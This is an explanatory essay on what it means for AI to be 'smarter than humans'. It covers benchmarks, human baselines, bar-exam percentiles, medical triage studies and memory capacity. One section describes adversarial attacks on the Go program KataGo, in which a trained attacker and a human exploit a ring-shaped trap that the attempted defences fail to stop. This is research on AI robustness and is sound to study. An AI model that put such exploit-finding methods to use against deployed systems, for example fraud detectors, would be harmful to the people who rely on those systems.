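# Whether AI systems outperform humans at finding information and reasoning, and what "smarter than humans" means

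## The question and the terms it needs

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) used to be mostly less smart than the smartest scientists and is now "mostly smarter than them", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Nobody can check that claim as it stands. "Smarter" might mean knowing more chemistry or choosing the better experiment to run next, and a system can be ahead of a scientist on one and behind on the other. The comparison also depends on which scientist is chosen, since a leading virologist is much harder to outperform on viruses than on earthquakes. It depends, too, on whether both sides can look things up, whether they get an hour or a week, and whether the AI gets one attempt or a thousand from which somebody picks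 the best.

An experiment could refute the claim once it specifies the ability, the people and the conditions. For example, people on both sides could agree on how to test whether an AI system answers more graduate chemistry questions correctly than chemistry professors do when both have thirty minutes and no internet. Without those details, someone who says AI is already smarter than humans and someone who denies it can both be right, because they can mean different abilities, people or conditions.

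### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the AI systems in this dispute run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For any sequence, it uses a huge set of numbers called parameters to compute how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. This probability is written *p*(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

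Training sets the values of θ. The developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Later rounds reward answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. Facts about brain haemorrhages end up spread across the parameters, and the model has no internal library of articles to look things up in. The parameters stay fixed after training, so talking to the model doesn't change them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, notes that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", meaning from the text they are given.

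The context is the text given to a model: the user's message, the conversation so far, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and any added documents. The model answers using only this text and its parameters. If a patient doesn't mention that her pain started within seconds, the model can't take that into account.

Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so later steps can build on earlier ones, much as a person uses scratch paper. Burnell and colleagues see substantial evidence that this helps, but say that a system's internal thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate.

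Tools work through the context too. A model can only output tokens, so to search the web it writes a request in an agreed format. Software outside the model detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then continues generating text.

### Model, harness and system

The model is the trained network alone. The harness is the software around it, which gives the model tools, manages what goes into its context and runs it through a task. The system is the model together with everything it runs with, including its instructions, tools, stored notes and any copies of itself that share the work.

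People often attribute a result to a model when it came from a whole system, and the difference can be large. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system anyway, partly because companies often don't disclose how the pieces fit together and partly because a bare model's score is a poor guide to the product people use. They acknowledge that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, which is a bit like judging a person more intelligent because she was given a calculator. The harness can also change what a test measures. In their example, a quiz on historical events measures the ability to search instead of memory if the system has web access.

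I would be tempting to treat this as a technicality.

It matters in practice, though. In the medical study described below, one of the three AI models searches the open internet before it replies and the other two answered without searching, so their scores don't measure quite the same thing.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the score is the share that a system answers correctly. Examiners set the pass mark, which is about 60%, whereas a human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose rules for who should be in that group and what tools they may use, but any baseline is better than an imagined "average human".

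Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score can reflect memory of the test rather than the ability the tester meant to measure. The risk is real because many good benchmarks are fully public. Testers usually guard against it by keeping the questions private or writing new ones.

### One headache, several achievements

Suppose a woman's head starts to hurt, and within a minute it is the worst pain she has ever had. She asks a chatbot, "awful headache came out of nowhere, what should I do?"

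A thunderclap headache is a severe headache that peaks in under a minute. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, an article on a checklist of headache warning signs, reports more than 100 published causes, many of them potentially fatal. The most common is subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the space around the brain, usually from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). The usual first test is an immediate CT scan of the head, according to the review *Post-stroke headache*. *Not Your Typical Thunderclap Headache* reports that the risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours, so she should go to an emergency department now.

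For a chatbot to get her there, the link between this kind of headache and bleeding must first be stored in its parameters. The chatbot must then recall the link, which means producing it from the parameters when it matters, without looking it up. The woman's message lacks the cue that an exam question about "thunderclap headache" would supply.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, come close to measuring the gap. They wrote ten new medical scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Given the full written scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults in autumn 2024 and had most of them work through scenarios with one of the same models. In these conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time.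 The parameters were the same in both tests, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Much of it seems to come from the context. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

Search means finding information in outside sources and judging which of it answers the question, so it can supply a fact that nobody recalls. People can search well without knowing any medicine, or search badly by stopping at the first page about migraine. Bean and colleagues let a control group use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted health websites. These people had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who consulted a model. The models date from 2024, so I wouldn't apply that ratio to the systems of late 2026.

 

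Reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from the information at hand, including ones that nobody has stored beforehand. Here it is harder than the textbook link between thunderclap headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage suggests. *Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Causing a Seizure* (Rainer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only half of the patients with an aneurysmal haemorrhage had a thunderclap headache. Most patients with a sudden severe headache also turn out not to have a haemorrhage. In *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues reviewed the records of 588 patients at a Norwegian hospital and found a subarachnoid haemorrhage in 9.9% of them, while 57.5% received an unspecific headache diagnosis. So the woman probably does not have a haemorrhage, but a chatbot that tells her to rest for that reason is making the wrong decision,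 because even a chance well below one in ten of a bleed that can kill her justifies a scan.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where only this step failed. The study tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on an asthma emergency. The system pointed out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, and then explained the sign away. In 28 of 32 responses to the asthma cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. The study's headline figure, that the system underrated 52% of emergencies, deserves some caution because it rests on two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. In four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the system made no such error in 128 responses.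 The test also used written cases and forced the system to choose between four levels of urgency. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test did not reflect typical use.

Competence means reliably bringing about the intended result in a real situation. For the woman in her kitchen, that result is arriving at the hospital, and even perfect reasoning isn't enough to get her there. Bean and colleagues observed several kinds of failure. Two participants sent nearly identical descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. Participants also didn't always follow good advice. Those using a model chose the right course of action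 in fewer than 44.2% of cases, against 56.3% for the models alone, even though they only had to pick from a list of five.

A neighbour who has never heard of an aneurysm can also achieve the result, by seeing that something is badly wrong and driving her to hospital. Doctors have the medical knowledge but can still miss the diagnosis. *Post-stroke headache* describes misdiagnosis as common when the neurological examination is normal.

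Newer models do fairly well on comparable tasks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how well models spotted warning signs and advised on urgency in questions about breathing problems, scoring each separately. In 50 responses to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs 44 times and gave acceptable advice on urgency 42 times. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 34 and 31. The questions differ from those in the older studies, so these results can't be used to measure a rate of improvement.

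### Ten faculties in DeepMind's framework

Psychologists have been classifying mental abilities for much longer than AI researchers have. Burnell and colleagues draw on that work to list ten faculties, and they propose comparing a system with a human sample on each one. The last two in the table are composites of the others. The right-hand column applies each faculty to the headache.

| Faculty | Definition | In the headache case |
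|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information | Reading the message |
| Generation | Producing outputs such as text, speech, movements and computer actions | Writing the reply |
| Attention | Focusing cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands | Picking up on "out of nowhere" |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction | Taking in a new medical guideline |
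| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Holding and producing the list of causes |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences by applying logical principles | Inferring that a haemorrhage is a live possibility |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | Recognising that a chat can't rule out a bleed |
| Executive functions | Supporting goal-directed behaviour through planning, inhibition and flexibility | Holding back the usual reassurance about headaches |
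| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain | Finding her a way to hospital without a car |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Noticing that she is playing down the pain |

Memory in this scheme covers both storing and recalling, which the headache example separates. Learning means acquiring knowledge, while memory means retaining it. A system that still recites an old guideline after reading the new one has failed at learning, whereas losing the new guideline after taking it in is a failure of memory. Search has no row of its own. It draws on attention, reasoning and tool use, the last of which is classified under generation.

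Acting competently doesn't fit into one row either. Executive functions cover much of what pursuing a goal requires, such as making a plan and suppressing an unsuitable habitual response. But whether the woman reaches the hospital also depends on her, the phone number and the ambulance. Burnell and colleagues accept this limit and say cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

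The framework classifies abilities by what a system achieves, whatever the mechanism. This makes it possible to compare a brain with a network of parameters, since they may reach the same answer in very different ways. The detailed entry on reasoning departs slightly from this rule by adding that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count, which is a condition on how the answer was produced. That condition seems hard to avoid, because a model that repeats a logic puzzle's solution from its training gives a correct answer but no evidence of reasoning. The same problem doesn't arise when testing memory, where repeating a fact seen in training is the ability in question.

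## Which humans, under which conditions

To claim that a system outperforms humans on any of these faculties, a tester must first choose which humans to compare it with. Law shows how much the result depends on that choice, because lawyers take standardised exams and researchers have been giving those exams to language models for years.

Typical adults are the easiest group to beat. Recent models know more law than a typical adult, but so does any second-year law student, so outperforming them means little. Professionals are harder to beat, but the word covers both someone who passed the bar exam last summer and a partner with thirty years in tax. People who call a chess program superhuman usually mean that it beats the best individual alive. A team can do better than its best member, since one lawyer may spot what another has missed.

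The widest comparison group is humanity as a whole. A model can take the bar exams of Thailand, India and the United States in an afternoon, which hardly any lawyer could do within a month, and still score below the best local candidate in each country. It would then be ahead of every individual in breadth, but behind humanity if "humanity" means whoever is best at each task.

### One bar-exam score, four percentiles

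When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) first assumed that score was correct and asked which test takers it would have beaten.

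The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it. The 90th-percentile figure seems to come from a chart for a February exam in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. February candidates score much lower, with a median of about 264 points compared with about 282 in July. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups.

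| Test takers | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The drop between the last two rows is simple arithmetic. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve around their average of 287.6, and he worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Now remove everybody who failed. The people who passed but scored below GPT-4 make up 62 − 31 = 31% of first-timers, and all those who passed make up 69%. Dividing 31 by 69 gives 45%. (Martínez writes "∼48th percentile" in his abstract, which is what the same calculation gives for a score of 300.)

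So GPT-4 goes from beating nine people in ten to losing to slightly more than half of them, without changing a single answer. For someone deciding whether to trust it over a newly qualified lawyer, the last row is the relevant one, and its written work looks poor there. The estimates do lean on the bell-curve assumption, so differences of a few points shouldn't carry much weight. The researchers behind the original test also rejected Martínez's conclusion when he circulated it in 2023, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

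Martínez then checked the score itself. In his own runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The written score was less reliable. The original graders were lawyers, but they didn't report using an official rubric or having any training as bar examiners, and they didn't grade blind at first. Martínez also objects that the exam is closed-book for people, while GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book" because its parameters hold so much of its training text. That seems a bit unfair to the model, since human candidates can memorise the law too. His objection that multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' daily work is stronger.

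### Law exams since GPT-4

Multiple-choice law questions have become much easier for models. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed 13 to 23 of 200 bar questions, for scores of roughly 88% to 94%. Descrybe sells a rival legal product and published the test to promote it, so these figures are only a rough guide. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, describes a model that answered every question correctly on the Law School Admission Test, so the test can no longer distinguish it from people who also get everything right. Ku used an officially disclosed test, so the model may have seen the questions in training.

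The results for written answers are more mixed. Professors at the University of Maryland have given models their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo would have received grades ranging from B+ to D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s and nothing below a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 got two A+s and nothing below a B+, which the professors call a good performance but "far short of superhuman" in the abstract reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They suspect a plateau but say the pattern could be noise in a small sample. The grades also can't show how far an answer surpasses the best student's, because the highest possible grade is an A+.

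In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), researchers mixed answers from eight models with those of 42 students on Thai bar-exam essays. The two best models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best student. Five of the eight models did no better than the median student. Whether AI outperforms law students on this exam therefore depends on which model is compared with which student.

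Exam format can also reverse a result. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with past top scorers on Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers' average on all four exams with objective questions. On written papers, each of five graders gave it a total 9 to 50 points below the human total.

All these tests predate the models released in autumn 2026, so they may understate what current systems can do. A percentile chart also goes out of date, even if the model stays the same, because the people taking the exam change. NCBE (2026), the organisation that writes the US bar exam, reported an average multiple-choice score of 140.7 in July 2026, down from 142.4 a year earlier, and ten jurisdictions that used to set this exam have switched to a new one.

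### Time, practice and pay

Whether AI systems outperform humans can depend on how much time both have. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. An agent is a system that works through a task by taking many actions with tools. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. When both sides had two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

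The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the human experts, which was a large advantage when time was short, but the experts made better use of extra time. The agents won by a wide margin at two hours and lost by a wide margin at 32 hours, so reporting either result alone would be accurate but misleading.

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, found a similar crossover when models and people with doctoral training in machine learning tried to reproduce research papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 led during the early hours, but the people overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. Both studies used models from 2024. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so people probably take longer to catch up, and on some tasks they may no longer catch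 up at all.

Practice also affects scores. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With more detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%, which would have lifted it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who had passed the exam. A human candidate who had never seen a bar question would presumably also benefit from a few examples. Ku found that changing the prompt made no meaningful difference to the scores of eight newer reasoning models, so this effect may have faded, at least on multiple-choice tests. Stopping the models from reasoning before they answered lowered the frontier models' scores by up to 8 percentage points.

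Bored or badly equipped participants also produce an artificially low human baseline, which makes the AI look better than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and its rules for human baselines would suit most other subjects. At a minimum, a company must state how many people took part, their qualifications and results, how much time they had, and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain the results are, and any important way their test differed from the AI's.

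In one of the standard's invented examples of good reporting, fifteen biologists with doctorates get eight hours, internet access without AI assistance, and $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. That baseline would cost $24,000 before bonuses, which helps explain why so many tests have small human samples or none. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could follow every rule while describing a bad test.

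### DeepMind's baseline of educated adults

Burnell and colleagues propose one human baseline for all ten faculties, drawn from a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this schooling because real-world tasks call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. The schooling requirement also makes the baseline a little harder to beat than a typical adult would be.

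The people would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and access to tools. The tester would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system at the 50th percentile for reasoning would match the median adult in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues consider a stricter test, whether the system beats everybody in the sample, but point out that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. One brilliant logician in the sample can raise the maximum a lot while barely changing the median. They also concede that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do. A thousand ordinary adults may include nobody who could design a vaccine, so a system could beat all of them at biology and still be far behind a good virologist. Their baseline suits the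 question of whether AI matches people in general, but it can't settle whether AI beats experts.

The rule about equal tools is hard to follow when a tool takes skill to use. If the system can write and run computer programs, giving an ordinary adult the same programming software won't help her much unless she can code. Taking the software away from both sides makes the comparison fairer, but then the tester is no longer testing the whole system, which is what Burnell and colleagues recommend.

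Harnesses make the problem worse because there is no obvious equivalent to give human participants, and a tester who can't see inside a company's system may not know what to match. The choice of harness can change a score greatly, as it has on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. There may be no perfectly fair rule, but publishing results both with and without tools would at least let readers see how much the tools contribute.

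### Average, best and worst attempts

Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a tester has to decide which attempts count. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs and reaches 68.8% in its best run. In another, human experts average 62%. If these figures came from the same test, the model would score below the experts' average in its mean result and above it in its best run.

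Repeated attempts can make an unreliable system look excellent. If a system solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That figure is fair only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a good automatic test can run ten attempts and keep one that works, but a patient with ten different diagnoses has no such test. A benchmark score that relies on an answer key to pick the best attempt therefore doesn't measure the performance she would get.

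Requiring reliability, by contrast, makes a system look worse. A system that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰). One success in ten may be enough when searching for new drug candidates but would be disastrous when dispensing drugs.

The worst case can be much worse than random failures suggest, because an opponent may deliberately search for it. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

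The attacker didn't play good Go. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. People could also learn this method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023 without computer help during play.

Developers then tried to fix the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring trick.

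This refutes the claim that KataGo is superhuman only if the claim means that no human can beat the program. KataGo is still stronger than any professional who plays ordinary Go, so it remains superhuman in typical play against opponents who don't know its weakness.

The contest is also uneven, because nobody has trained a machine on huge numbers of games against one professional to find her blind spots, and she might have some. But she would probably notice the ring after losing to it once or twice, whereas KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games, so the same trick can keep working. That seems a real human advantage, though how much it matters depends on the job. Someone who wants a Go teacher can ignore the flaw, but a similar one in a bank's fraud detector would be a serious problem.

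### Why ten people aren't enough

Suppose six out of ten people succeed at a task, while an AI system succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Ten people are too few to show that the system is better, because another ten might have had four successes or eight.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible success rates for the wider group from which the ten people came. Statisticians construct it so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. A good version for small samples is the Wilson interval:

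(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, this becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The system's 80% is inside that range, so this comparison does not show that the system is better than the group. With 60 successes among 100 people, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, and 80% is well above it.

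That calculation treats the system's 80% as exact, but that figure is uncertain too. If it came from eight successes in ten attempts, its interval would run from about 49% to 94%. The formula also accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for how the people were chosen. Ten of the tester's colleagues would give the same interval as ten people chosen at random if both groups scored the same.

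The same problem appears in real data from the Thai bar exam. The eight models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the 42 students averaged 12.0. Scores varied so widely within each group that the difference between the averages would typically move by about two points by chance (its standard error). The models' one-point lead is therefore no evidence that they were better as a group.

### Testing people and AI together

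Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI research should shift its attention from systems that beat people to teams of people and AI. They say that benchmarks steer what developers build, so a field that rewards systems for beating people unaided will produce replacements for workers and neglect skills such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty.

They have some evidence that an AI's score when working alone doesn't fully show how well it works with people. One study they cite found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make a human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. In another, on creative work, non-experts came closer to expert quality when they used a language model for feedback on their own writing, while experts did worse when the model did the main writing for them. The drop that Bean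 and colleagues measured when their models had to talk to ordinary users is consistent with these findings.

Team tests are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy because people vary in skill and motivation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers in other fields already know how to run experiments despite such variation, and that cheap tests with simulated users could screen systems first. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people, so tests with real participants would still be necessary before deployment.

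The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues' objection is that solo tests answer a different question. They largely accept this, and they don't want to abandon solo tests. A team score can't settle whether an AI system is smarter than a person, because a good result might come from the system or from a user who is unusually good at catching its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues list users' skill at working with AI as an important confounding variable. But if a hospital wants to know whether its doctors should use the system, the solo score is a poor substitute for watching them use it.

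Their proposed first experiment would answer both questions by comparing four conditions on the same real software problems: programmers alone, AI alone, programmers working with AI in real time, and programmers and AI taking turns.

### What a complete comparison must state

A claim that an AI system outperforms humans is complete enough to check when it states:

- The task: what the system and the people had to do, in what format, and whether the questions or answers could have been in the training data.
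- The system: the exact model and version, its settings and instructions, its harness and its tools.
- The people: how many there were, how the tester recruited them, their qualifications, and the wider group they stand for.
- The conditions: the time, tools, practice, pay and number of attempts on each side, including every difference between the two.
- The scoring: who or what graded the answers, whether human graders knew which were the AI's, and whether the result is an average, the best of several attempts or the worst case.
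- The uncertainty: the number of runs and an interval around both the human and the AI result.
- The cost: what each side spent to get its result, including failed attempts and the work of checking answers.

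## Storing and recalling facts

AI systems are probably furthest ahead of people in knowledge of facts. This knowledge is also fairly easy to test, because a question about a painter's date of birth has one right answer. But a system that stores a huge number of facts can still get many questions wrong without detecting the errors, and it may be unable to retain anything a user tells it.

### Parameters, context and outside stores

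An AI system can hold a fact in its model's parameters, its context, or an external store such as a database, a file of notes or the web.

| Place | Capacity | How long a fact lasts | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Perhaps trillions of bits in a very large model | Until the developer trains the model again | Retrain the model or edit its parameters |
| Context | Millions of bits | Until the conversation ends or the harness drops the text | Add a correction |
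| Outside store | As much as the disks can hold | Until somebody deletes it | Change the entry |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution opened. If there are about 500 possible years, storing the right one takes about nine bits, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

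The context is small by this measure. If it has room for a million tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷), each token carries at most 17 bits, so the whole context holds at most 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. On the estimates below, a model with a trillion parameters could store roughly 100,000 times as much in them.

Facts in a model's parameters are much harder to correct than facts in a database or a conversation. If a pharmacy starts closing at six instead of eight, a database operator can change one entry, and a user chatting with a model can add one sentence. The parameters contain no such entry. Researchers have found and edited individual facts in them, in work that Bojie Li cites, but one change in the world can affect many answers, including whether the pharmacy is open at seven.

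### How many bits fit into a parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information a language model's parameters can store. The researchers trained models on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A model can't infer these random details from other facts, so the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored to reach its accuracy.

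The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training text, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The models could use these facts to answer questions, such as one about somebody's birthday, and weren't limited to reciting the original sentences.

Ordinary training text makes facts harder to store because much of it contains little worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact had appeared 100 times in training, but only 1.3-fold if it had appeared 1,000 times. This fits the common experience that models answer questions well about famous people and poorly about obscure ones. Putting a marker before the useful text, much like a website's name at the start of an article, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

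Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead of biographies in *How much do language models memorize?* They measured how much more compactly a trained model could encode the strings it had seen, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave only 0.78 bits per parameter, though this was the amount the models achieved, not the most they could hold. Bits per parameter therefore depend on what the model has to memorise and how it trains.

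A model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the lower capacity would hold all of it more than 140 times over. This is a big extrapolation, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 700 times fewer.

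### How many bits a person remembers

Landauer (1986) estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* that an adult's long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. One of his methods used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard short pieces of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who hadn't seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses, then divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake sixteen hours a day for seventy years (about 1.5 billion seconds) would take in some 3 billion bits before any forgetting.

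Another method assumes that memory stores each picture as a random code, and that people wrongly recognise a new picture when its code matches an old one. Fewer mistakes therefore imply longer codes. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that adults who picked the right picture from a pair 93% of the time would need 13.8 bits per picture, enough to tell about 14,000 pictures apart. Landauer also estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each.

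These methods agree on the order of magnitude, and Merkle claims no more accuracy than that for the estimate. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) cites a detailed critique of Landauer's estimate, along with his reply. Mollica and Piantadosi's own best guess is that an average adult English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, which would be about 1% of Landauer's total.

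Other researchers estimate storage capacity from the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) and get far larger numbers. Mollica and Piantadosi cite an upper bound of 10¹³ bits based on the synapses in the cortex. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound for the brain of about 10¹⁴ synapses times about 5 bits each.

| What the estimate covers | Bits |
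|---|---|
| What an adult remembers, according to Landauer | 10⁹ |
| Facts in a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each | 2 × 10¹² |
| Random strings in a trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| Upper bound from synapses in the cortex | 10¹³ |
| A trillion parameters as a computer stores them, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Upper bound from 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Depending on the rows compared, the model holds 3,600 times as much as a person, or the brain holds 250 times as much as the model. Neither ratio means much, because each compares an amount shown to be remembered with an amount that could be stored. Landauer counted what people could demonstrate in tests, whereas the model's 2 bits per parameter describe what it could store after ideal training. The fairest hardware comparison is between the 16-bit parameters and the synapses, where the brain's upper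 bound ranges from slightly below the model's to about 30 times as high.

People and models also store different things. Merkle notes that Landauer's estimate of human memory left out skills such as riding a bicycle. A model's parameters have to hold grammar and methods of reasoning along with facts, but they don't record everyday personal details such as where a particular woman left her keys. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more physical capacity than their memories require. If so, the spare capacity is useful, and counting only the bits in use undervalues the brain.

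The comparison does support the weaker claim that, at 2 bits a second, no one could take in as much information in a lifetime as a very large model can store.

### Breadth of knowledge

Models can recall nearly all the general knowledge expected of an educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assessed commonsense, science, social science, history and culture at the level most well-educated people would have encountered. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 and GPT-4 scored 8.

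Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to find where models' knowledge runs out, and tested 201 models on most of them. The questions ask for facts that nobody can deduce, such as the year a minor museum opened. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not do measurably better than older models of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period. Apparently, better training can improve a small model's reasoning without making it larger, but storing more arbitrary facts takes more parameters.

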